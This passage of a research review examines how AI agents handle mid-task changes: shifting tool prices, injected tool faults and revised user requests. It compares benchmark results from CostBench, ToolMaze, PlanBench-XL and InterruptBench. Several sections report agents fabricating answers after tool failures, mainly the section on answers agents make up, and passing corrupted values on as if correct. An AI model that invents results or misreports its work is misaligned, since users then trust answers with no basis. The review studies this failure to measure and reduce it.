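Bans changed the reference path more than cost changes did, but lowered the agents' performance less. Liu, Qian and colleagues infer that cost changes are harder because they are unannounced, so an agent must detect them before it can replan. This is plausible, and Kraishan found related evidence with tool faults. Agents detected three kinds of fault that produced an error message at almost the same rate, but detected a fault that produced none 32 percentage points less often.

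CostBench itself cannot show that silence causes the difference, because a cost change also requires more calculation. When a tool is banned, the other tools keep their prices. An agent that wrote down every path and its cost can cross out the paths that use the banned tool and choose from the rest, allowing for what it has already done. When all the prices change, every total on the list is out of date, so the agent has to add up the remaining costs again even if it noticed the change immediately.

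The distance between the two reference paths counts how many calls differ in the final answer, so it does not measure this extra work. A long calculation can change only one call or none. A ban may produce a very different path that is easy to find because only a few alternatives remain.

Tool removals give another reason to doubt this explanation. They are also silent, but they did not consistently lower scores, which suggests that silence alone is not enough to cause a large fall. This doesn't refute the explanation, because removals also changed the reference path the least and reduced the number of paths.

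A direct test of whether agents fail because they don't notice a price change would make the same change in two sets of runs and announce it in only one. If the agents did equally badly in both, noticing would not be the problem. CostBench has no announced cost changes, so we don't know how much of the failure comes from not noticing them. The agents' written reasoning could also provide some evidence, because an agent that mentions the new prices and still chooses the wrong path has noticed the change but failed at a later stage.

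*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes a small example of such a failure. A model fine-tuned on tool use had to work out the original price of a ticket from its discounted price of 18.8. The discount factor in the tool's documentation had changed from 0.2 to 0.1, so the answer should have been 188. The model stated the new factor and wrote out the division 18.8 / 0.1, but gave the result as 94, which is 18.8 / 0.2. This is a single case chosen to illustrate an error, but it shows that a model can read and repeat a new figure without using it in its answer.

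Agents can also respond badly to prices that stay fixed throughout a task. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a budget of 50 units and tools that cost between 5 and 50 units per call. In one experiment, they raised or lowered the prices of the tools recommended for each task in the original dataset by up to 50 per cent and left other tools' prices unchanged. The agents saw the prices at the outset and received a running account of their spending, but the success rates of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano still depended heavily on these prices.

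Part of that effect is unavoidable, because higher prices make it harder to finish within a fixed budget. But when the researchers added a planning program that estimated the future cost of each proposed call, the price changes affected the same models much less, so the models could have found affordable alternatives more often than they did on their own. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to stay with familiar tools and explore too little. The experiment shows that seeing the right prices isn't enough for these models to adapt well, but it tested only two small models and changed prices before the task began, so it is weak evidence of how often stronger agents overlook a price change in the middle of a task.

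### How much money a wrong path wastes

Even when exact matches fall sharply in CostBench, the agents often overspend by almost nothing. Suppose an agent has two steps left, which cost 18 and 22 units separately or 39.9 units with a combined tool. The combined tool is cheaper by 0.1 units. Then the separate prices move by 6 units each, to 24 and 16, and the combined price rises to 40.1. An agent that sticks with the combined tool now fails the exact-match test, although it overspends by only 0.1 units.

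This is typical of the design, because all the remaining paths include the same steps, and a rise in the price of one step raises the cost of every path by about the same amount. The best path therefore depends only on the small random amounts in the prices of the combined tools. An agent that misses a cost change but otherwise continues sensibly will usually waste a few tenths of a unit on a task that costs around 100 units.

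When nothing changed during the task, departing from the reference path added little to the cost. On average, GPT-5 spent 0.06 units more than the reference path in five-step tasks. The greedy rule, which matched the reference path only 10.8 per cent of the time, spent 0.269 units more, or about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

Redundant calls are much more expensive, since each costs at least 15 units. Leaving out runs in which the agent repeated a successful call or continued after reaching the goal lowers GPT-4o's average overspend from 1.179 units to 0.228, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 2.221 to 0.2. These agents would save far more by keeping track of their progress than by comparing paths more carefully.

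The edit distance can also exaggerate small losses. In an example that CostBench uses to explain its measures, the reference path costs 83.40 units and the agent's path costs 84.33, about 1 per cent more. But the two paths have no calls in common, so the normalised distance is 1, the highest possible value.

These small differences make the test demanding, because an agent has to calculate the totals and cannot find the best path by rough estimation. When the researchers increased the random amounts in an experiment with fixed prices, exact match rates rose, presumably because the best path stood out more clearly. Some failures at the standard setting are therefore near ties that an agent might have resolved correctly if the cost differences had been larger.

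The exact match rate is best read as a measure of how often agents find the precise optimum. It falls by 20 and 40 points after prices change, but this does not show that agents would overspend by 20 or 40 per cent or miss a fare that had doubled. The agents' instructions also state that their performance depends "solely" on total cost. An agent that took this literally could reasonably decide that a difference of 0.1 units was not worth a long calculation.

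### Missing costs and excluded runs

Liu, Qian and colleagues do not compare total costs in runs where something changes, because an agent can end up with a lower total by luck. Overspending could still be measured from the last change onward. After that point, nothing happens that the agent could not foresee, so a program can compute the cheapest way to finish from wherever the agent is. The difference between this cost and what the agent then spends would measure how well it replanned. It would also distinguish an agent that wastes 0.1 units from one that starts the entire task again, since both fail the exact-match test.

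The researchers also exclude from their path scores any run in which the agent does not reach the goal within 20 steps, and they ignore failed tool calls in the remaining runs. They do this to measure how well agents find low-cost plans separately from how well they call tools correctly. This is reasonable for comparing planning skill, but it hides some of the ways a change can derail an agent. If a ban sends an agent into a loop of failed calls until it runs out of steps, the exact match rate omits that run instead of counting it as a failure.

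In a made-up set of 100 runs with a ban, an agent matches the reference path in 60, reaches the goal by another path in 20 and does not finish the other 20. Its exact match rate is 75 per cent among completed runs, but would be 60 per cent if unfinished runs counted as failures.

In the experiments with changes, the researchers also exclude runs in which fewer events occurred than planned, for example because the agent finished too early. They argue that including these runs would be unfair, since those agents faced fewer disruptions. They then compare the models only on tasks where all the planned events occurred for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set of 381. The effect of these exclusions is probably larger when several events are planned, because an agent has more opportunities to finish before the last one.

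### Newer models

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores should not be taken as estimates of what agents can do at the end of 2026. No rerun of CostBench on 2026 models appears to have been published, and the project's code page lists none. The code is public and includes a setting for runs with a single cost change, so others could repeat the experiment and add a version in which the change is announced.

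The closest test with more recent models keeps its prices fixed. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer within a budget. A local search cost 18 units, and a call to a more thorough research tool cost 260. For some questions, the local documents did not contain the answer, so the agent had to use the research tool.

Wu and colleagues then varied the budget between runs. With the tightest budget, GPT-5.4 could not afford the expensive route and never took it. With a larger budget, it could afford that route but took it in only 3 per cent of cases. The model knew its budget from the start and the price differences were large, so an unannounced change or nearly equal prices cannot explain this result. This failure differs from the one in CostBench, where an agent has to compare several routes to the same result, but it suggests that at least one newer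 model still had trouble adjusting its choices to costs.

Newer models also struggle when useful tools are unavailable. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set shopping-related tasks with 1,665 tools. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90 to 11.36 per cent when they blocked the most tools. Those tasks involve searching a large collection for suitable tools and have no prices to weigh, so the fall cannot be compared with the 5 to 10 points that GPT-5 lost after a tool ban in CostBench.

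Newer models also do not always adapt better. In the household tasks of *AdaPlanBench*, where agents learn about constraints one by one, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 67.75 per cent and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 34.53 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the constraints slightly more often, in 91 per cent of cases compared with 90 per cent for GPT-5. Its accuracy was lower because of plans that met the constraints but fell short on other criteria, such as whether they would accomplish the task.

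## Fault-injection experiments: tools that fail, disappear or return wrong data

CostBench did not establish whether agents respond badly to silent changes because they fail to notice them. Fault injection can help answer this, because researchers can break the same tool in the same task more than once and vary only what the agent sees.

### How researchers break a tool

To inject a fault, researchers place a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls on to the tools but returns an error message or an altered result for a particular call.

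*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in an ordinary run, then runs the agent again with a fault added. As long as the agent repeats its earlier calls, it receives the recorded responses, so the tools behave differently only because of the fault. Once the agent makes a new call, the program sends it to the real tool. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents in 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. When agents failed, they usually accepted a wrong result as correct and carried on, and they seldom crashed.

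Other experiments differ in what the agent sees after a fault, which may be an error, a wrong result, or a tool that only looks like a substitute for the one it needs. They also differ in whether the agent should call the tool again, switch to another, or stop.

### The same task with an error or with wrong data

Zhu and colleagues compare announced and silent faults most directly. Their test, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools for travel, shopping, office work and similar purposes. They run each task without a fault and then with four kinds of fault, each either announced or silent and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call to a tool, while a permanent one affects every call. Every model receives the same false responses, so no model faces milder faults than another.

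The announced faults come with messages such as "Too Many Requests" for temporary faults and "Tool Permanently Removed" for permanent ones. The researchers give a 404 error as an example of both kinds, but in their full set of messages they list it only for permanent faults. An agent can therefore usually tell from the message whether to retry, which makes diagnosis easier than it often is in practice.

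For the silent faults, a language model wrote wrong results that an agent should be able to detect with common sense alone. For example, a tool might return a negative price, the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, or a confirmed order without an order number. The researchers corrupted values that later steps use, so an agent that accepts them will usually fail the task.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the nine models completed. Their instructions did not mention that tools might fail.

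| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary wrong data | Permanent wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

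Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of the tasks when every tool worked. This fell to 49 per cent with errors that would have disappeared on a second call, and to 27 per cent with permanent errors. When tools returned wrong data, it completed only about 6 per cent, with little difference between temporary and permanent faults, probably because an agent that accepts a wrong result has no reason to make the second call that would have worked.

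DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong model, handled temporary errors almost perfectly, losing less than 2 points, but it fell to 12 per cent or less when tools returned wrong data. The tasks and the position of the fault were the same in both cases, so this is much better evidence than CostBench provides that agents often fail because they don't notice a problem.

A success rate also reflects everything else that can go wrong in a task. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate a recovery rate:

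recovery rate = runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered / runs in which it met the fault

An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a temporary fault, takes another path around a permanent one, or stops when no other path exists, even if it does not complete the task. Averaged over the four levels of difficulty, Sonnet recovered from about 60 per cent of temporary errors but completed only 49 per cent of those tasks, so in some runs it got past the error and failed later. It recovered from 28 per cent of permanent errors. When tools returned wrong data, it recovered from only 5 per cent of temporary faults and 7 per cent of permanent ones.

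The paper's main finding is that recovery rates are 37 percentage points lower for silent faults. The instructions in those runs warned agents about faulty tools. Without the warning, Sonnet's average gap was almost the same, at 38 points.

The researchers also conclude that agents waste many calls after silent faults. This conclusion is less convincing, because their measure of waste gives every failed run the maximum score, however few calls the agent made. Sonnet's waste score of 92 per cent when tools permanently returned wrong data therefore mostly reflects its failure to complete the tasks.

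Recovery from faults improved only slowly with model size. Among six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point gain in success without faults but only a 5-point gain in recovery. This is weak evidence of a general trend because the six models come from four developers and differ in more than size.

### When wrong data does less harm than an error

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, found by contrast that a small model, Qwen3-4B, completed fewer tasks with announced errors than with partial, outdated or false data. They added these faults to existing tests of customer service and tool use. The model completed between 6 and 15 per cent of tasks with the various announced errors, 21 per cent with partial data, 29 per cent with outdated data and 34 per cent with false data.

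A likely reason is that the announced errors in this experiment prevent a call from taking effect, while the silent faults change only the response. If an agent cancels an order and gets a garbled confirmation, the order is still cancelled, so the agent may complete the task without noticing the fault. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, later steps need the corrupted values, so an agent that overlooks the corruption can rarely succeed.

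Silent faults are harder to notice, but they do not always do more damage. The damage depends on what the agent does with the wrong information. A wrong hotel price is harmless if the agent would have chosen the same hotel anyway, but it costs money if it leads the agent to pay for the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten groups of tasks. Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 points. In the one exception, Qwen3-8B gained 6 points on 50 airline tasks, which could be due to chance.

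A model's score without faults poorly predicted how well it coped with them. Qwen3-4B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 each completed 71 to 73 per cent of one large group of retail tasks when the tools worked. With faults, Qwen3-4B completed 25 per cent, GLM-4.7 44 per cent and MiniMax-M2.5 61 per cent.

### Retry, switch or stop

If a fault persists or goes away by chance, the success or failure of a retry doesn't show whether the agent made a sensible choice. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding in advance whether the agent can succeed by retrying, must switch tools, or can no longer complete the task. But they use the impossible tasks only to train agents. The tests they built on give credit only for completed tasks, so an agent that correctly stopped would score zero.

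Zhu and colleagues do score stopping. Their tasks have four levels of structure, with 100 tasks at each level. Tasks at the simplest level have only one path, and stopping after a permanent error counts as success. At the second level, the agent can use a substitute for a step. At the third, part of the task has alternative sequences of tools, and at the fourth, several parts do. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Sonnet completed at each level, again without any warning.

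| Structure of the task | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Right response to a permanent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 87 | 36 | 6 | Stop and report the failure |
| A step with a substitute | 81 | 57 | 55 | Use the substitute |
| Alternative sequences | 79 | 61 | 23 | Take another sequence |
| Several parts with alternatives | 61 | 42 | 24 | Find another way through each affected part |

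Sonnet was fairly good at using a simple substitute. It did much worse when it had to switch to another sequence of tools, and it almost never stopped correctly. In one published example of a typical failure to stop, a date-conversion tool failed permanently, but an agent went on to call later tools that depended on the missing date.

The low score for stopping may partly reflect the instructions, which required agents to complete every part of the request and didn't cover what to do if a part became impossible. Carrying on was a poor decision, but it seemed to follow those instructions.

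Agents usually start by retrying a failed tool when the task can still be solved. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks that remained solvable despite unreliable tools. After the first failed response, the models called the same tool again in 44 to 76 per cent of cases and gave up immediately in less than 12 per cent.

Neither how often a model retried nor how many calls it made was a good guide to its performance. For example, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, the best model, and GPT-4o, one of the weaker ones, both retried often. Tian and colleagues argue that a response has to fit the particular fault, so agents need to diagnose faults correctly more than they need a general habit of retrying or switching.

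Their results by fault type fit this explanation. On average, the models solved 58 per cent of tasks when a tool returned the right result in an unexpected format, but only 26 per cent when the agent made a suitable call and some of its inputs were lost or altered on the way to the tool. In the second case, repeating the call unchanged may produce the same failure, and the agent has to work out which input did not arrive intact.

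Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved 51 per cent of all tasks, GPT-5.4 45 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41 per cent and Kimi-K2.6 21 per cent. The models would have failed some of the tasks even with reliable tools. To measure how much the faults contributed, Tian and colleagues ran five models on a sample of 200 tasks with and without faults, and the models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher without them.

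In 49 per cent of the failed runs, the agent kept making calls without recovering. In another 27 per cent, it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. Because both failures are common, simply telling agents to be more or less persistent would probably help some runs and harm others.

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked only at the agent's next action. They took 300 partly completed tasks, replaced the result of an important tool with an error and added a suitable substitute to the list of tools. They then sorted each response into one of five categories: using the substitute ("replace"), using some other tool for a different action ("alter"), retrying the broken tool, refusing to continue, or anything else. The table shows the percentage of responses in each category for six of the twelve models.

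| Model | Replace | Alter | Retry | Refuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7 | 16.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

These models retried much less often than those tested by Tian and colleagues, perhaps because an obvious substitute was available. Sun and colleagues consider replacing the tool the best response, but a single retry can also be reasonable if the fault might be temporary. Their test ends after one action, so it cannot distinguish an agent that would retry once and then switch from one that would retry forever.

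In a separate test, Sun and colleagues removed a necessary tool before the model made its plan, so the right response was to refuse. GPT-5 refused in 75 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 per cent and Qwen3-VL-235B in 7 per cent. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-235B had been almost equally good at using a substitute in the earlier tasks, where refusing would have been wrong. An agent that switches tools well can therefore still be very bad at recognising when to refuse.

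### Finding another route in a large collection of tools

An agent can easily use a substitute tool that is already on its list. But in PlanBench-XL, a set of 327 retail tasks by Liu and colleagues, agents have to search for tools among 1,665. They can search by the information a tool accepts, the information it provides, or both, and each search returns up to 30 tools. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls, and the agent must work out the intermediate steps itself. To check a refund, for instance, it might first need a tool that finds the order number.

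The researchers choose which tools to block before each run. When a search would have returned a blocked tool, the agent gets a replacement. If the blocked tool looked up the status of a refund, the replacement could be one of three kinds:

- a tool that returns an error, such as "endpoint unavailable"
- a tool that returns a wrong value, such as "tuna" as the refund status
- a tool with a related but different function, such as looking up the status of the order.

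At least one complete route to the answer always remains open.

Wrong values did the most damage in all four models tested with each kind of block. Agents passed a wrong value on to a later tool in 42 per cent of cases; GPT-5.4 did so in 56 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B in 76 per cent. Agents never passed on an error message, although they sometimes kept searching for tools that needed the failed call's missing result. Tools with a different function made up at most 3 per cent of the replacements that agents called, which suggests that agents read tool descriptions more critically than tool results.

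The length of the remaining route also mattered. GPT-5.4 solved about half the tasks when nothing was blocked and around 30 per cent when only one route remained. Its success rate fell to the 11 per cent reported earlier only when that route was the longest possible.

The agent may have struggled because the remaining route was longer, rather than because it was bad at replanning. Tasks with longer solutions were harder even when the researchers blocked nothing, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the agent a set of tools that allowed only the long route from the start, with no broken tools to distract it. If it still solved about 11 per cent of the tasks, the length of the route would explain the result.

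Agents often failed to use tools they had already found that could have helped them recover. In failed runs with blocks, 71 per cent of their unhelpful calls came when they had already found a working tool that would have brought them closer to the answer. In 43 per cent of these cases, the tool came from a search more than two searches back. The agents tended to call tools they had found recently, even when an older result was more useful.

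GPT-5.4 also tended to stop too soon. In about 81 per cent of its failures with blocked tools, excluding wrongly formatted calls, it told the user that it could not find the answer, even though the instructions stated that every task had a solution. Sonnet made the opposite mistake when it failed to stop in Zhu and colleagues' impossible tasks, so we can't describe agents in general as too persistent or too quick to give up.

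Liu and colleagues choose the blocked tools before the run, so an agent in their experiment never loses a tool that it has been using successfully. When it searches for a tool, it finds one that is already broken. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can find another route, but not whether it can revise a plan that was working. A traveller who finds a hotel website offline before booking anything has an easier problem than one whose hotel booking fails after they have paid for the train.

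### Answers that agents make up

When a tool fails permanently, an agent can admit that it has no answer or invent one. Inventing one is worse, because the user then has no reason to look further.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents fabricate answers when tools fail. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and injected nine types of fault. Some of the errors were real. For example, the researchers changed a file's permissions so that the operating system blocked the agent from opening it. They ran each model 525 times with faults and classified its final answers as correct, fabricated or honest failures.

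| Model | Fabricated, % | Honest failure, % | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| All four | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. Comparing only their success rates would hide this difference, which makes DeepSeek-V4 much safer to rely on.

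How runs ended depended heavily on the type of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38 per cent of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15 per cent ended in a fabricated answer and 78 per cent in an honest failure.

Kaynar and colleagues then tested whether the content of the tool's response caused this difference. They kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35 per cent of runs after receiving partial data, 20 per cent after an empty result and 16 per cent after a message that the data was unavailable. The effect was clear for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated answers in 25 per cent of runs after partial data and in none after the message. It was small for Llama-3.1-8B, which still fabricated answers in 33 per cent of runs after the message.

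"Fabrication" covers two different mistakes here. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. It failed to notice that rows were missing, but it didn't invent any numbers. The other mistake is making up a figure after seeing an error, when the agent has enough information to stop.

Researchers cannot always tell whether an agent could have noticed missing data. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that after the same fault, one agent may later find information that contradicts the wrong result, while another never does. If both give a wrong answer, an ordinary success rate treats them alike, even though the first ignored evidence and the second may only have failed to look for it. With the revenue table, a row count would have revealed the problem if the agent had requested one.

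In tasks with lasting faults, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated an answer in 21 per cent of runs where they repeated a visibly failing call at most once, compared with 7 per cent of runs where they repeated it at least three times. They argue against the common explanation that agents make something up because they have tried a broken tool repeatedly and run out of options.

This comparison doesn't show that retrying makes an agent more honest. Runs with partial data had the most fabrication, and they count as having no retries because partial data doesn't produce a visible error. When the researchers looked only at runs where access was refused, the fabrication rate was between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried. The comparison does show that most fabricated answers don't follow a long series of failed attempts.

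*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on their instructions. Nearly all of the variation was explained by whether the tool's response indicated a failure, and agents that were told about the failure reported it honestly. Kaynar and colleagues, however, found that agents sometimes fabricated answers even after a clear refusal, and that Llama-3.1-8B did so often. An error message may therefore prevent fabrication in some models but not in others.

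Models also failed in different ways in PlanBench-XL. When tools were blocked, Llama-3.3-70B ended 72 per cent of its failed runs with a wrong value that no relevant tool result supported, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 66 per cent. Gemini-3.5-Flash usually kept searching without reaching an answer. Some of the wrong values came from tools that answered a different question, so again the agents had not always invented them.

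### How often tools fail, and whether a fault changes the plan

Researchers make faults far more common than most users would experience. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, every faulty run has a problem at a step the agent needs. Sonnet's fall from 77 to 6 per cent is therefore an estimate of what happens when it meets such a problem. If only one task in a hundred contained wrong data of this kind, its overall success rate would be

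0.99 × 77 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 76 per cent

and the user might not notice the difference.

Faults can matter in long tasks even when they are fairly uncommon. If each call has a 5 per cent chance of failing, an agent that makes 12 calls has a 46 per cent chance of meeting at least one fault. Chen and colleagues normally gave each call a 40 per cent chance of a fault, with up to five random faults per task. They also tried lower rates on 402 retail tasks with Qwen3-4B.

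| Chance of a fault per call | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|
| No faults | 64.3 |
| 5% | 53.2 |
| 10% | 49.0 |
| 20% | 35.3 |
| 40% | 21.6 |

Even at the lowest fault rate, Qwen3-4B's success rate was about 11 percentage points lower than without faults. Some of this loss may come from tools that the researchers blocked for the whole task, since those blocks do not depend on the fault rate. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and stronger ones would probably lose less.

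Not every fault is an environment change in the sense used here. If a flight search times out once and works on the next call, the best plan is the same except for one repeated call, so the agent has to retry but not replan. Chen and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Kaynar and colleagues average their results over both such faults and lasting ones, so these averages don't measure how well agents replan.

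Permanent faults require more adaptation, but most of these experiments introduce them the first time an agent calls a tool. The tool was never available to that agent, even if it was described as available. CostBench's banned tools also fail when the agent tries to call them. In both cases, the agent doesn't have to decide which of its earlier results are still valid.

STT-Arena, by Hui and colleagues, comes closer to a real mid-task change because its triggers can alter the environment or the available tools partway through a task. For example, a ticket office could close at six o'clock after the agent has reserved one of two tickets there.

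The agent can ask a simulated user to clear up an ambiguity or confirm a change, but this user reveals only the original request and their stated preferences. The researchers judge the result against a list of conditions for success. An agent that had reserved one ticket before the office closed would have to find another way to buy the second and keep the first if it was still useful, which a test that breaks a tool on its first call does not check.

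## Simulated-user experiments: preferences and goals that change

When the traveller changes their mind, the request itself changes, unlike when a tool breaks. The agent must then work out which parts of the original request still hold, which results are now useless and whether it has to undo anything. Researchers replace the traveller with a simulated user so that they can test this many times under the same conditions.

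The simplest simulated user is a script of messages that researchers write in advance and a program delivers at set points in the run. Every agent gets the same words, but the script can't answer questions. A second language model can also play the user, following private instructions that might include the customer's name, booking number, wishes and level of patience. It reads each message from the agent and replies in character, so it can answer questions, but it may phrase the same change differently in two runs or mention it too early.

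### Four things that can happen to a request

| What happens | In the Berlin trip | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| An added requirement | The hotel must also accept a dog | Keep the whole request and check the current choice against one more condition |
| A correction | The trip is on Saturday, not Friday | Replace one detail and redo whatever depended on it |
| A replaced goal | The traveller drops the trip and wants a refund for an earlier one | Abandon the plan and keep only general facts, such as the traveller's name |
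| A preference not yet stated | The traveller has never liked flying and mentions it on seeing the flights | Discard the flights, although nothing has changed |

An agent that obeys only the latest message would do well when the user replaces a goal but badly when the user adds a requirement, because it must also remember earlier ones, such as the budget. Results for one kind of change are therefore weak evidence about the others. CostBench's preference changes, which can swap several preferences at once, are closest to a replaced goal.

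### Interrupting an agent on a website

Zou and colleagues study additions, revisions and retractions with InterruptBench, a test released in April 2026. It has 165 tasks on five websites: a discussion forum, a site for software projects, a map, an online shop and the shop's management pages. The agent clicks and types to complete each task and normally has up to 30 actions.

The researchers started from existing tasks with known answers. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed first request and a later message correcting it. The first request lacked a detail (for an addition), contained a mistake (for a revision) or included an unnecessary condition (for a retraction). The two messages together mean the same as the original task, so a program can check the result against the original answer.

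The researchers first let the agent carry out the flawed request to the end. They then replay the first 60 per cent of its actions, insert the message and let the agent continue.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed, calculated from the published counts. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
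|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

All six models used the messages. Revisions helped most because an agent that never hears about a mistake almost always fails. Retractions, usually the mildest kind of change, helped least.

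Each model scored about the same for all three kinds of change, probably because the final task was the same in each case. The scores don't show how much the user's change of mind lowered performance, because the figures in brackets are only a floor and no agent was given the correct request from the start.

In a further experiment, the researchers wrote first requests with several flaws and corrected them in up to three messages of mixed types. After the third message the agent again had the full original task, but Opus completed only 42 per cent of tasks, at least 10 percentage points fewer than after a single message. DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen3 also did somewhat worse, while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well. This is only a rough indication, but the same request seems to be harder for some models when it arrives in several pieces.

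### Wasted steps

Zou and colleagues also compared the number of actions in runs with and without the message. The last two columns of this table cover only runs with a revision. "Rescued" runs succeeded with the message and failed without it, and "failed" runs failed either way.

| Model | Extra actions, addition | Extra actions, revision | Extra actions, retraction | Actions in rescued runs | Actions in failed runs |
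|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −8.1 | 7 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8 | −2.6 | −5.4 | 8 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −6.7 | 8 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −6.4 | 9 | 17 |
| Qwen3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −5.8 | 6 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −1.7 | 7 | 15 |

Interrupted agents often took fewer actions than the agents they were compared with. However, the comparison agents were still pursuing a flawed request and could spend many steps looking for a product that didn't exist, so the difference doesn't mean that interruptions save work.

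The last two columns are a better guide to waste. Failed runs took at least twice as many actions on average as rescued ones. Some of the failed runs probably involved harder tasks, but success rates also rose quickly in the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off. An agent that had not adapted by then rarely did so later.

After an addition, Haiku took no more actions than before but wrote about 1,700 more tokens (words or parts of words) per run. Sonnet wrote 671 more and Opus 138 more. In runs that failed with or without the addition, Haiku wrote about 2,600 more.

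### Why earlier clicks make a change of mind costly

In the hotel task described earlier, tool calls only add information, so the agent can ignore an outdated result. On a website, however, filters, form text and basket contents from earlier actions remain until someone changes them.

Zou and colleagues describe an agent that had to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It had already entered a starting point and requested the route when the user asked it to start from Randyland, a local art museum, instead. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and had the site recalculate the routes before answering.

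The consequences of a change therefore depend on what the agent has already done. If the traveller to Berlin switches from Friday to Saturday before the search, the agent just searches for a different date. If a Friday ticket is already in the basket, the agent must also remove it, or the traveller will pay for both. After payment, the traveller may owe a cancellation fee, or the ticket may be non-refundable.

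This is a reason to expect late messages to do more harm. Zou and colleagues tested four positions, from 20 to 80 per cent of the way through a run, and concluded that late messages hurt weaker models but help the strongest. The evidence is poor because the published results appear to contain a copying error. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results on every website at three of the four positions, and Qwen3 and Mistral also share a row. Among the models without duplicated results, Opus rose from 47 per cent with the earliest message to 57 per cent with the latest, and Sonnet fell from 47 to 42. With 165 tasks, a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

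### Adding a requirement without breaking the budget

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tests whether models do worse when a requirement arrives late by giving them the same requirements either all at once or in stages. It uses 120 travel requests, each with a budget and up to three other requirements, such as a type of room or cuisine. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B received all the flight, hotel and restaurant data with the request and called no tools, so the experiment tests how well a model revises a written itinerary.

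| Order of the requirements | GPT-4o within budget, % | Llama 3.1 70B within budget, % |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52 | 44 |
| Budget added last | 63 | 67 |
| Another requirement added last | 47 | 45 |

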